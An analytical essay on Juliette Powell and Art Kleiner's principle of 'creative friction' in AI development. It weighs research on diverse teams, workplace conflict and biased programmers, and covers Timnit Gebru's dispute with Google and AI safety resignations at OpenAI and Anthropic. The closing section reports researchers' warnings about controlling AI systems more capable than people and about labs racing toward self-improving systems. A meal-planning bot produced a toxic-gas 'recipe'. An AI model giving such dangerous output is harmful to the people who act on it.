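# Juliette Powell's principle of creative friction in AI development

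## What the principle says and where it comes from

In *The AI Dilemma* (2023), Juliette Powell and Art Kleiner set out seven principles of responsible technology for the people who build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence. The last is "Embrace creative friction." Creative friction occurs when people with different priorities or knowledge disagree and reach a better decision as a result, though the process is slower and less comfortable. Powell and Kleiner hold that AI becomes safer when such people argue over a system, take their time, and can raise problems without fearing for their jobs.

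Powell is a technologist and sociologist who runs the consultancy Kleiner Powell International and teaches at New York University. Kleiner is a writer and editor on management who edited PwC's magazine, *strategy+business*, for some years. Their book grew out of Powell's sociology thesis at Columbia University, which the trade publication SupplyChainBrain lists as "The Limits and Possibilities in the Self-Regulation of Artificial Intelligence". Powell returned to university in 2017. In the CXOTalk interview *Building Ethical AI* (2024), she recalled that many companies were then publishing their own principles of responsible technology, and that much of it looked to her like "greenwashing". She compared the companies' codes, tried out her hypothesis on engineers she knew in several countries, and drew the seven principles from what the codes had in common.

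The thesis was about whether companies could be trusted to regulate themselves. "The short answer was no," Kleiner told Jane McConnell on the podcast Imaginize World. He described one of the cases that prompted Powell's thinking. A contractor was writing programs to scan social media, and the programs kept finding hate speech and predatory behaviour towards minors. She asked the client whether to track it. The client refused because knowing would create legal liability, and asked for a system that would keep the company from learning about it. The thesis's conclusion is in some tension with a principle that firms would have to carry out themselves. Kleiner argues that neither forceful regulation nor leaving companies free to do as they like is fully acceptable, so firms will have to govern themselves in part whatever the law does.

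The book lists seven principles in this order: be intentional about risk to humans, open the closed box (make systems understandable to outsiders), reclaim data rights for people, confront and question bias, hold stakeholders accountable, favour loosely coupled systems, and embrace creative friction. The first four concern AI systems, and the last three concern the organisations that make them. Under those last three, someone must answer for harm, the organisation's parts must be separate enough for staff to isolate a fault before it spreads, and people inside must be able to disagree.

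### Three claims in one principle

The principle joins three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

The principle is partly about who takes part. Kleiner sent a question to Powell's CXOTalk interview, asking how an organisation could credibly show that it takes risk into account, and Powell replied with principle seven. She said that organisations make better decisions when both their staff and their decision makers are diverse, because "there's always somebody asking a question". The group deliberates for longer, she said, and its decision "tends to cover more people". Her definition of diversity in a speakers' agency profile, *Juliette Powell*, includes education, neurodiversity, culture and view of the world as well as sex and race. There she describes creative friction as "bringing in different kinds of voices". She also recommends that developers invite the communities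 a product will affect to imagine its best and worst outcomes with them. She says this produces better technology whether or not the developers are themselves a mixed group.

Another claim is that anyone involved in developing software should be able to bring problems to light "without fear of reprisal", as the publisher's description of the book puts it. This is called psychological safety, a term associated with the Harvard professor Amy Edmondson, who also endorsed the book. It means that members of a group share a belief that they can raise concerns and admit mistakes "without fear of embarrassment or retribution", in Edmondson's words as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Innovation Depends on Intellectual Honesty*. The article also argues that safety alone does not produce healthy debate, which is a good reason to keep the two claims apart. People from different backgrounds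 may still be too frightened to tell their manager about a problem, and engineers with the same training may report every fault they find but all miss the same one.

The remaining claim is about pace. "Friction is what prevents the smoothness from running away from us," Kleiner told SupplyChainBrain, which interprets the principle as a balance between the speed of innovation and procedural guardrails. Powell concedes that wide consultation in diverse groups takes more time, more energy and often more money, but Kleiner sees the delay itself as a safeguard because it gives people a chance to notice where a project is heading.

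Descriptions of the book sometimes group these claims differently. The library summary of Powell and Kleiner's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) puts "diverse thinking" under the principle on loose coupling, and "trust, thoughtfulness and psychological safety" under creative friction. Kleiner's website also lists diversity of thought and creative friction separately, but Powell's 2024 answer puts diversity at the centre of principle seven. Testing the principle therefore means testing each claim on its own evidence, because support for one does little to support the other two.

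### The four logics of power

Powell and Kleiner do have a definite view about which differences matter most. In the book's chapter *Four Logics of Power* they argue that people judge AI systems in four ways, each with its own priorities, and that none of the four is inherently right or wrong. (Their own term for the technology is "Triple-A systems", meaning systems that are autonomous, adaptive and algorithmic.)

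In the engineering logic, the customer comes first, meaning the company that buys or licenses the technology. The pleasure of solving a hard problem that only a handful of people could solve comes second. The people whom the product will affect come third, and only for some engineers. Others leave them to the design, marketing, legal and public relations departments. Kleiner credits engineers with loyalty to the quality of their work, but he points out that software has no equivalent of the Hippocratic oath, and no certification like that of a mechanical engineer who is responsible for a bridge. Programmers expect to release imperfect code and learn from what happens, which he says works well until the unintended consequences start to affect people.

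Corporate logic prioritizes profit, growth and competitive advantage. Powell and Kleiner call it "inherently narrow" because warnings that do not fit what customers seem to want get lost on the way up. In many technical teams, a graphics specialist prepares the slides that senior executives see, and may include only what the sponsors are expected to like. Concern for reputation works against this narrowness, but in Kleiner's experience it is usually weaker than the other pressures on a business.

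People who reason by the government logic want to protect a territory from outside threats and serve the people in it. They see AI as something to use, invest in and regulate. They have trouble getting expertise because the state cannot pay specialists what private firms pay. They also face temptation, since a politician can turn the same tools on rivals, and a government that regulates AI also gains new powers over its citizens by using it.

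Adherents of the social justice logic put people above efficiency, profit, security and control. They ask what will happen to those with the least power to object, and they want companies to prove that a system is harmless instead of leaving the public to prove harm. They work through petitions, walkouts, leaks and whistleblowing. Powell and Kleiner describe blind spots in the other three logics but none in this one, which makes the chapter uneven. This logic presumably has some too, since someone who considers only the people a system might hurt can undercount those who would gain from it or who suffer under the human procedure it would replace.

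Kleiner's statement of the principle follows from this scheme. He said on Imaginize World that when people representing the four logics "come together in a room" to discuss what to do, the result is the book's creative friction and a way through the dilemma. Such meetings seem to be rare, and Casey Cerretani, an engineering executive interviewed for the book, called their absence "the big missing gap".

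An invented case shows what the meeting is supposed to achieve. A company has built a program that flags suspected fraud among 100,000 people who receive a benefit, 1,000 of whom are cheating. The program catches 800 of the cheats, but it also flags 5 per cent of the 99,000 honest claimants, or 4,950 people. Four people must decide whether to release the program.

The engineer is satisfied because the program meets the contract's targets for detection and false alarms. The company's sales director wants to deliver this quarter, before a rival does. The official from the benefits agency has to stop fraud and answers to a minister who wants results. The fourth person, who works for a claimants' group, works out that 86 per cent of the 5,750 people flagged have done nothing wrong, which nobody else had reason to calculate. She asks what happens to them. The official explains that a flag suspends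 payment until a caseworker reviews the file, and admits that the agency has staff to review only about 1,500 files a year. Most of those flagged would wait years for their money.

The engineer can now propose a stricter threshold. The program would catch only 500 of the cheats, but it would flag just 990 honest people, and the caseworkers could manage the total of 1,490 files. The sales director accepts a six-week delay in return for an amended contract, and the official agrees that payments will continue during the review. The agency misses 300 fraud cases it might have caught, and two thirds of those flagged are still innocent. But each of the four had a fact or a question that the others lacked, and the engineer could not have learned the number of caseworkers just by being more careful.

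If the sales director in the same case could simply overrule the others, the meeting would have taken an afternoon and changed nothing. Powell and Kleiner write, "None of the four logics are in control," and they ask each side to understand why the others think as they do. This is clear enough as a description of how four people should listen to one another, but the chapter has no rule for who decides if they still disagree afterward.

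Kleiner describes a similar real case, in which a Dutch government program used predictive analytics to identify people likely to commit child welfare fraud. Those it picked tended to be single parents, people with more than one job, and immigrants from Morocco and Turkey. By his account, the government forced 26,000 people to repay benefits, many lost their homes, and the authorities separated 1,500 children from their parents. Nobody can know whether involving a claimants' advocate would have stopped it, but the officials charged with looking after citizens plainly did not ask the questions an advocate would have asked.

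### Ease and the illusion of control

Powell's keynote slides from autumn 2023, *The A.I. Dilemma*, list the priorities of the engineering logic as "efficiency, and seamlessness". Much of what she and Kleiner write about friction argues against seamlessness. They object to frictionless design, which removes every step at which a user might slow down, hesitate or think.

The argument starts from people's need to feel in control of their lives. Powell said on CXOTalk that easy products provide this feeling, as when someone presses a button and a parcel comes. The buyer may not need the product or be able to afford it, but buying was so easy that they considered neither question. Real control, in her view, means taking the time to compare costs and benefits. Kleiner makes the same point about clicking to accept cookies, since users cannot tell what else the click does. He cites Sheena Iyengar,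 a management professor at Columbia, who told him and Powell, "Control is always difficult. If it's easy, it's probably not real control." The book calls feeling in control without having real control the "illusion of control". Its remedy, in a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, is for people to raise their "own awareness and ability first".

A small example comes from the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE, which in June 2023, the summer the book was published, launched a web tool that used AI to make recipes from whatever customers had left in the kitchen. PAK'nSAVE's *Savey Meal-bot* (2023) promised "easy-to-make" recipes, and users only had to type in their ingredients and read the result. Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) reported that a user named Hehir typed in ammonia and bleach, which give off toxic gas when mixed,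 and received a recipe for "aromatic water mix". The site's disclaimer said that users had to be over 18, that no human reviewed the recipes, and that the company did not guarantee they would be "suitable for consumption".

The customer was thus formally in control and had accepted the risk, but the tool had no step at which a customer or employee would stop and look at the list of ingredients. Hehir was not much alarmed and thought "you'd have to be a real idiot" to follow the recipe. The chain kept the tool running until March 2025, and by then it had produced some 88,300 recipes. The useful friction would have come from someone inside the company who asked before the launch what would happen if a customer typed in the contents of the cupboard under the sink. The episode is a weaker case for slowing customers down, since a confirmation box would have done little for someone who did not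 know that the two chemicals react.

Even if easy control is probably not real, as Iyengar remarks, difficult control may not be real either. A privacy form with forty switches is hard work and may leave its user no better informed than a single button would. Powell acknowledges that nobody will do a cost-benefit analysis before every car journey, so a designer who accepts her argument still has to choose the few places where a pause is worth the time and effort.

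### David Stark and the sense of dissonance

The idea that friction is good for organisations is older than the book. Its best-known statement in sociology is *The Sense of Dissonance* (2009) by David Stark, a professor of sociology at Columbia, Powell's own university. Stark observed that firms spend a good deal of effort settling what counts as good work, and thought many of them would do better to leave the matter partly open. He called an organisation that does this a heterarchy, meaning that several standards of value compete within it and none overrides the others. Disputes about what matters continue, instead of going up to someone who can end them as in a hierarchy, so people have to keep justifying their work to colleagues who measure it differently.

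Stark based the argument on close observation of three companies under pressure to change. One was a machine-tool maker in Hungary during and after the last years of communism. Another was a new-media start-up in New York, before and after the internet bubble collapsed, in a trade where people could not agree whether a website was a magazine, a shop or a community. The third was a Wall Street investment bank, where he studied a trading room that the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed. In each company, he found that rival standards made people examine assumptions they would otherwise have left unexamined, and that this helped the company adapt. In a note on his website headed *Innovation*, he uses this finding to argue against Bill Gates's hope for a "frictionless capitalism", which he thinks would end innovation.

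Powell may well have taken her phrase from Stark's chapter on the start-up, "Creative Friction in a New-Media Start-Up". She studied sociology at the university where Stark taught it, and her keynote includes a slide headed "Dr. David Stark's Research, Columbia University". The two books also share a structure. Stark's publisher describes "multiple logics of worth", Powell and Kleiner describe four logics of power, and neither book has one logic ruling the rest. The slide documents her debt to his research, but it is only an inference that she took the phrase from him.

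If Powell and Kleiner borrowed the idea from Stark, they changed its purpose. Stark wanted to explain how firms discover new things to do when markets are uncertain, whereas Powell and Kleiner want firms to notice harm before they cause it. A company might be very good at the first and poor at the second. Stark's three case studies are of firms that coped with upheaval, so they cannot show how often the same quarrels leave a firm stuck. They also did not test whether mixed teams decide better than uniform ones. Yet Powell uses his work to support that claim in the keynote, where the slide after the one with his name reads "More Diverse Teams Deliver". Stark's later study of video game development teams fits the claim better than his 2009 book does.

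## What studies of diverse teams show

The notes to a May 2024 podcast credit Powell with a stronger claim than the one she made on CXOTalk. According to the notes, the most diverse teams earn the most because they deliberate the longest. Her source is probably Stark again, since he helped run an experiment in which people traded for real money. The experiment found that prices were more accurate in diverse groups, but it did not find that those groups earned more or deliberated longer.

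*Ethnic Diversity Deflates Price Bubbles* (2014), by Levine, Apfelbaum, Stark and colleagues, describes an experiment with small stock markets in Texas and Singapore. Participants received the information needed to work out a stock's true value, and they kept any profit they made. The researchers randomly assigned them either to markets where every trader had the same ethnic background or to markets that included at least one trader from another ethnic group. Prices in the diverse markets fitted the true values 58 per cent better. In the uniform markets, traders accepted inflated prices more readily and tended to make the same mistakes, and prices fell further when bubbles burst.

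Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that diversity caused the improvement. It provides little evidence about earnings, because in this kind of market the traders as a group end up with their starting cash plus the dividends on their shares. When one trader overpays, the extra money goes to another trader, so a diverse market can price its stocks far more accurately without raising average earnings.

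The traders saw one another beforehand but then traded through computers without talking, so they did not deliberate either. Levine and colleagues think people place too much trust in the decisions of others who resemble them, and that everyone checks more carefully in a mixed group. If that is right, some of the benefit of diversity comes before any argument.

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Samuel Sommers showed 29 six-person mock juries a summary of the trial of a Black defendant. Some juries were all white, and others had four white and two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes on average, and the all-white juries for about 38. The mixed juries also discussed more of the facts and got fewer of them wrong, partly because their white members were more careful than those in the all-white juries. This is close to what Powell says about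 diverse groups. However, race was an obvious issue in the case, and the effect may well be smaller when a group is choosing a threshold for a fraud program.

The studies that measure earnings are weaker. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *Delivering through Diversity* (2018) that companies in the top quarter for ethnic diversity among executives were 33 per cent more likely to have above-average profit margins than those in the bottom quarter. When Jeremiah Green and John Hand (2024) tried to reproduce McKinsey's results with S&P 500 companies, they found no significant relationship. They also pointed out that McKinsey had measured profits over the years before it counted the executives, so companies may have become profitable first and appointed more diverse leaders later. Powell's claim combines a finding about deliberation with a doubtful one about earnings, and none of these studies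 shows that better deliberation raises earnings.

### Video games and overlapping groups

Stark's largest study of teams, *Game Changer* (2015), examines what allows them to make something both new and good. De Vaan, Stark and Vedres followed the careers of 139,727 developers through 12,422 video games released between 1979, when the industry began, and 2009. (The number of games is 23,422 in a press release from Warwick, where Stark also worked, and 16,507 in a related paper by the same three researchers, *Disruptive Diversity and Recurring Cohesion*.) For each game, the researchers recorded everyone who made it and which of 105 stylistic elements it contained, such as side-scrolling, in which the characters move across the screen from left to right.

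The researchers define a game changer as a game that stands out from others and that critics also regard as outstanding. They measured distinctiveness and critical acclaim separately because a team can make a very odd game that nobody likes, or refine a familiar formula into a game that reviewers love. Stark says in Columbia University's *Game Changing Innovation Is Rooted in Diverse Experiences and Knowledge* that "lots of teams can be creative without being successful".

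The researchers also distinguished social distance, meaning who had worked with whom before, from cognitive distance, meaning how much the developers' experience of different styles of game varied. Studios often hire people who have already worked together, so a new team usually consists of several older groups. Sometimes two of these groups share a member, which Stark and Vedres call a structural fold. De Vaan and colleagues found that teams were most likely to produce a game changer when their groups overlapped and had dissimilar knowledge. The dissimilar knowledge supplied unfamiliar ideas, and the people who belonged to both groups helped the others tolerate those ideas.

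In the University of Warwick's *Secrets of innovation revealed in study of global video game industry* (2015), Stark explained how a shared acquaintance can help colleagues consider unfamiliar ideas. A developer cannot make sense of a new colleague's proposal, but someone she trusts tells her that he has worked with this person before and that she should listen. She then listens long enough to find out whether the idea, which she might well have dismissed otherwise, is any good.

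Stark suggests that a manager with ten people form two groups of six or seven, with some people serving on both, rather than the two groups of five that most managers would make. Two separate groups of five leave 25 pairs of people who never work together. Two groups of six share two members, which reduces the number of such pairs to 16, and two groups of seven share four members, which reduces it to nine. When the groups overlap like this, any two people who don't work together have at least two colleagues in common who can explain each to the other. Putting all ten in one group would let everyone work together, but they would probably come to think more alike.

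In the invented case of the benefits program, the woman from the claimants' group is a stranger to the other three people at the meeting that Powell and Kleiner recommend. Stark's finding suggests that her question about the people flagged would get a better hearing if someone in the room had worked with both her and the engineer. Such people are likely to be scarce, since few have worked for both a software company and a claimants' group. A company could give people this experience by seconding staff, but an advocate who has spent years among the engineers may also become less willing to object.

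*Game Changer* is an observational study, so it cannot rule out that something else produced both the teams and their successes. For example, a studio with plenty of money can hire developers with unusual backgrounds, keep its best people together between projects, and give them time to make a better game. The differences it measured were also fairly narrow. Someone who has made racing games and someone who has made horror games know different things, but both want the game to succeed, whereas the four logics of power divide people over what success would be.

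In an earlier paper on business groups, which Stark summarises on his website, he and Vedres found that groups with structural folds, where membership overlaps, performed better but were less stable. Stark also told Warwick that an organisation needs people who will say "don't rush it". This agrees with Powell and Kleiner about pace, but it is his advice to managers rather than a finding from the study of games and careers, which did not compare hurried teams with patient ones.

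Vedres later applied similar methods to gender. In *Inclusion unlocks the creative potential of gender diversity in teams* (2023), he and Orsolya Vasarhelyi analysed 4,011 video game projects. They measured inclusion by how much the women and men on a team had worked together before, how strong those ties were, and whether women were at the core or the edge of the team's network. They measured creativity by how distinctive a game's features were compared with those of earlier games. Without inclusion, gender diversity was not linked to greater creativity. Where inclusion was highest, a one standard deviation increase in diversity was associated with a 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviation increase in creativity. This is a small gain, enough to move a team from the middle of the ranking to about the 52nd to 54th percentile.

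Teams with a single woman who was closely integrated into a network of men were less creative. This result may not apply directly to a lone ethicist or community representative on an AI project, but it counts against the idea that one well-liked outsider is enough. Studios that brought in women first and built working relationships afterwards became more diverse and more inclusive than studios that recruited people who already had such ties. A company therefore doesn't need to wait for trust before it hires, provided that it builds those relationships afterwards.

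Georgia Tech (2026) reported on research by Ramachandran, Tereyagoglu and Unal, who also studied video game development teams. Repeated collaboration helps a team work smoothly, but they found that it can also leave the team without debate or new ideas, which hurts commercial success. This is consistent with *Game Changer*, in which the successful teams had some members who knew one another and others who did not. The research is more relevant than Stark's work to Powell's claim about earnings, but it examined how well teammates knew one another, not how diverse they were.

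The timing of disagreement also seems to matter. Stanford's business school describes a study of 117 teams on Gigster, a platform where freelancers build software for clients. Goldberg and colleagues used an algorithm to analyse more than 800,000 Slack messages between over 400 people. The most successful teams diverged in their thinking while they were generating ideas and converged when they had to coordinate the work.

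Success in that study meant delivering on time and satisfying the customer, which are the priorities of Powell and Kleiner's engineering logic. The data would not reflect harm the software did to someone unless it bothered the customer. A team that stops disagreeing once building starts may be excellent by this standard and still miss a fault that appears only in testing, when acting on an objection is most disruptive. For safety, it may be better to agree on the plan but leave people free to reopen it if they find something wrong.

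Vedres and Stark (2026) extend their argument to a general theory in *Tension and Invention*. Drawing on jazz combos, business groups and video game developers, they argue that tension drives innovation, and that people who equate efficiency with creative success misunderstand how organisations work. Their argument applies only when uncertainty is radical and somebody organises the friction. Both conditions hold for much of AI development, but the book is about invention, and inventive products aren't necessarily safe. For example, a new way of persuading children to spend money inside a game could be distinctive and please critics.

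### Averages across hundreds of studies

The wider literature on diverse teams is far less encouraging than the studies above. Boudreau and Kaushik (2024), in *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, describe the theory as fragmented and the causal evidence as limited. They distinguish three ways in which varied knowledge could affect a team, which researchers have mostly studied separately. People may combine ideas that nobody had put together before, divide the work so that each does what he or she knows best, or get on better or worse because of their differences. The first two occurred in the benefits case. The official contributed a specialist's knowledge of staffing, and the stricter threshold came from combining it with the engineer's knowledge of the program. Their differences could also have made them get on so badly that neither happened.

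*The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), the most comprehensive meta-analysis on the subject, pools 2,638 results from 615 reports. Demographic diversity, diversity in job-related traits such as training, and cognitive diversity all had positive average correlations with performance, but each was below 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At a correlation of 0.1, about 53 of every 100 teams with above-median diversity would also perform above the median, compared with 50 if there were no relationship. The relationship was somewhat stronger for complex tasks and work that required creativity, which includes much of AI development.

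Earlier meta-analyses disagree about which differences help. Bell, Villado and colleagues, in *Getting Specific about Demographic Diversity Variable and Team Performance Relationships* (2011), found a small benefit from diversity of professional function and small disadvantages from diversity of race and sex. Stahl, Maznevski and colleagues, in *Unraveling the Effects of Cultural Diversity in Teams* (2010), pooled 108 studies of 10,632 teams and found that culturally diverse teams were more creative and had more satisfied members, but also had more conflict and held together less well. An average effect near zero can therefore combine real gains and losses, and a manager who could keep the gains and avoid the losses would do better than the average.

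Research on conflict bears on creative friction more directly than research on diversity does. Psychologists distinguish task conflict, or disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, or hostility between the people doing it. For some time they expected the first to help teams and the second to hurt them. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (2003), by De Dreu and Weingart, found that both correlated negatively with team performance, at −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012), by De Wit, Greer and Jehn, reviewed 116 studies of 8,880 groups and again found a negative correlation for relationship conflict, at −0.16, but practically none for task conflict, at −0.01.

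On average, arguing about the work neither helps a team nor harms it. But De Wit and colleagues found that task conflict had better results among senior managers than at lower levels, in studies that measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance, and where it was less closely tied to personal hostility. The first two conditions favour Powell and Kleiner, whose four people in a room are making a single important decision. The last is harder to meet, because task conflict and personal hostility rise together in most teams. For example, a colleague who says that a design will hurt people can easily sound as if she is accusing its designer.

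*Why Differences Make a Difference* (1999), by Jehn, Northcraft and Neale, gives a more specific reason to worry about the four logics. The study of 92 work groups separated differences in information from differences in values, meaning disagreement over what the group's real task or mission should be. Differences in information improved performance through task conflict. Differences in values made people less satisfied, less committed to the group and more inclined to leave. Varied information helped more when members had similar values.

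Kleiner's statement of the principle on Imaginize World calls for both kinds of difference. His engineer and his advocate know different things and disagree about what the project is for. On the evidence from Jehn and colleagues, a company that wants only a better product should look for people with varied knowledge and a common goal. Powell and Kleiner could fairly reply that a common goal leads a group to forget the people outside it, and that a group may need to be less happy to be safer. The study did not measure harm to outsiders, so it cannot settle whether less happy groups cause less harm.

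### Biased programmers or biased data

Novelty, reviews, prices and punctual delivery are poor measures of how many people a product has hurt. *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) comes closer because it measured bias in AI systems' predictions. In this experiment, about 400 AI engineers each wrote a program to predict how well people would do at mathematics. The researchers randomly gave some engineers better training data, some stronger incentives to be accurate, and some a reminder about bias or technical advice on how to reduce it.

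The researchers then collected 8.2 million predictions and compared them with the actual mathematics scores of about 20,000 people. They also ran audits, altering details about the person being assessed to see whether the prediction changed. This let them separate the effects of the data and the engineer, which is nearly impossible with a commercial product because one company chooses both.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the programs. About a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the engineers, who worked harder and responded more to incentives when the data were good. Women, members of minorities and engineers who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased programs than other engineers.

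This result weakens the simplest argument for diverse AI teams, that people from groups that suffer discrimination will build systems that discriminate less. But the experiment also supports a different argument. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of programs by engineers from different groups gave better results. If two programs make errors of the same typical size, averaging their predictions reduces the mean squared error by 10 per cent when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and by 30 per cent when the correlation is 0.4. Neither engineer has to be better than the other for this to work. Something similar happened in the trading experiment, where the uniform markets suffered because their members made similar mistakes.

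Averaging does not correct an error that every program shares, however, and biased training data produce that kind of error. It is also not friction in Powell and Kleiner's sense, because the engineers worked alone and a computer can average their predictions without anyone having to listen to anyone else. The experiment did not include an official or a claimants' advocate who might have asked where the data came from. That would have been the most useful question, given how much of the bias came from the data. In a company, acting on the answer could mean paying for new data and missing a launch date, and an engineer who asks has to raise the question with the people responsible for the budget and the schedule.

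## What conflicts inside technology firms show

Powell and Kleiner asked engineers whether they could raise such questions at work. In a chapter that the book's publisher, Berrett-Koehler, has put online, they write that several people at large technology companies told them conversations about the clash between social justice and efficiency "never happen" inside the firm. Some systems engineers report directly to the chief executive or the head of finance, so distance from the top cannot fully explain why these conversations don't happen.

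Casey Cerretani, who has run teams of hundreds of developers at several of these companies, blamed growth. He said that Microsoft's cloud business was growing by more than 70 per cent a year, and that companies growing so quickly don't "go back and do a lot of housekeeping". Powell and Kleiner take "housekeeping" to mean any concern about harm to vulnerable people, though the word could equally cover old code and missing documentation. But Cerretani said explicitly elsewhere in the interview that he can easily imagine malicious uses for the systems he builds, that this troubles him, and that his employers hardly discuss it.

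The filtering that Powell and Kleiner describe under corporate logic can keep most warnings from reaching the top without anyone deciding to suppress them. If four managers in a chain each pass on 70 per cent of the warnings they receive, only 24 in every 100 get through, and the awkward ones are probably the most likely to be lost.

They also argue that many companies become more secretive so that their leaders don't have to confront a clash of values. Because this secrecy is a choice, better reporting channels would do little about it. The contractor who scanned social media had no trouble reaching her client, who did not want to know. Kleiner told Imaginize World that Powell had come across "lots and lots of examples" of this kind. However, the chapter names only one of the engineers it draws on and gives no count of the others, and people who agree to talk to authors writing about responsible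 technology may be more troubled than their colleagues. The interviews help explain how a warning gets lost, but they are not evidence of how often it happens.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, for which they interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and found it hard to show results in numbers because prevented harms can't be counted. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on, which Stark's findings suggest is a serious loss. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

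Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about Power*, looked beyond ethics specialists and large technology companies. They collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, which ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether a whole industry should exist. Many of these software engineers could see a problem but had no power to solve it, and their own insecurity and their employers' incentives discouraged them from trying. This complicates Powell and Kleiner's advice that people should first raise their own awareness and ability, because many of these engineers were already aware of the problem. Both studies rely on workers' own accounts, though, and a manager might have described some of the same disputes differently.

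### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google is unusually well documented, and both sides have given their accounts. In their chapter on the four logics of power, Powell and Kleiner use Tristan Harris, another former Google employee, as their example of a technologist who spoke out, and they do not mention Gebru's dispute. Her case would have suited their argument better, since Google had hired her to study the harm that AI could do.

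Timnit Gebru joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team, of about a dozen people, with Margaret Mitchell. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that the two women learned in September 2020 that 40 colleagues had met, without inviting their team, to discuss the future of large language models, the text-generating systems that now underlie chatbots. That month Gebru began writing a paper on the risks of these models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reviewed earlier research and contained no new experiments. It warned that training the models used a great deal of energy, that the training text was too large for anyone to document properly, and that the models would repeat the prejudices in that text. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, knew about the paper in October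 and told Gebru that he would learn from reading it.

A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Kacholia sent a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to Gebru but not give her a copy. The unnamed critics found the paper too casual and too bleak, and maintained that Google had designed its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems. Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply in which she asked how she could revise the paper. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had carried out the order.

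On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made its reviews more transparent in future. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had prepared her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately, citing the email to the list as a reason.

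Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned, according to TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022). Dean told staff that the paper fell below Google's standard because it left out recent work on energy efficiency, and that its authors had not followed the approval process. Simonite reports that the paper had already passed internal review, and the conference Gebru had submitted it to later accepted it. Gebru blamed censorship, racism and sexism. She told MIT Technology Review that the paper had 128 citations and that she had sought comments from people who build language models and people likely to disagree with her. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship".

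A missing citation is easy to add, and academics often argue about such things. Gebru could not have that argument with her critics because she did not know their names and could not read their objections herself. She told MIT Technology Review that psychological safety came first on the list of principles she and her colleagues drew up themselves for the company.

By then the dispute was also personal, and task conflict had become hard to separate from relationship conflict. One Google researcher told Simonite that some colleagues avoided Gebru, or avoided certain technical topics, because they feared an argument about race and gender. Gebru agrees that one such argument became heated but says it forced people to notice how Google treated women. Google said it kept its criticism of her paper vague because managers feared she would circulate it. The hostility does not excuse this secrecy,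 which could only have made it worse.

Google afterwards put its responsible-AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, and began to consider progress on diversity in senior leaders' performance reviews. It also required more input from lawyers and product teams on research into sensitive or commercial topics, which gave the people with most to lose from critical research more influence over it. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had removed confidential documents, and Bengio left for Apple. That May, the company announced a larger role for language models in its search engine and voice assistant. Gebru expected other large technology companies to blacklist her, according to an interview in Fortune (2022), and set up an independent research institute with $3.7 million from charitable foundations.

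The case is good evidence that a company can punish the criticism it hired someone to provide. It is much weaker evidence about whether Google's products would have been safer if she had won. She was defending a survey of known risks, not a specific change to a product, and Google could have accepted her final offer without changing any of its models.

### Disputes at AI laboratories

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led a team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had much more to do. The company dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. The board then formed a safety committee that included Altman.

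The same month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, and within about a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up agreements that barred criticism about risks, to let staff report dangers anonymously, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

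The protests of 2024 therefore changed a policy quickly. But the agreement was an easy target because a journalist could obtain the document and OpenAI could easily withdraw it. Leike complained about computing power and priorities, which are much harder to change, and his team no longer existed to benefit from any change.

Resignations continued. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly left within the same week in February. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted the most attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both of racing to build systems that could improve themselves. The Associated Press reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with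 warning about the dangers of AI development*).

Coxon saw different problems at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they believed they must get there first because no rival would be as responsible.

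Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

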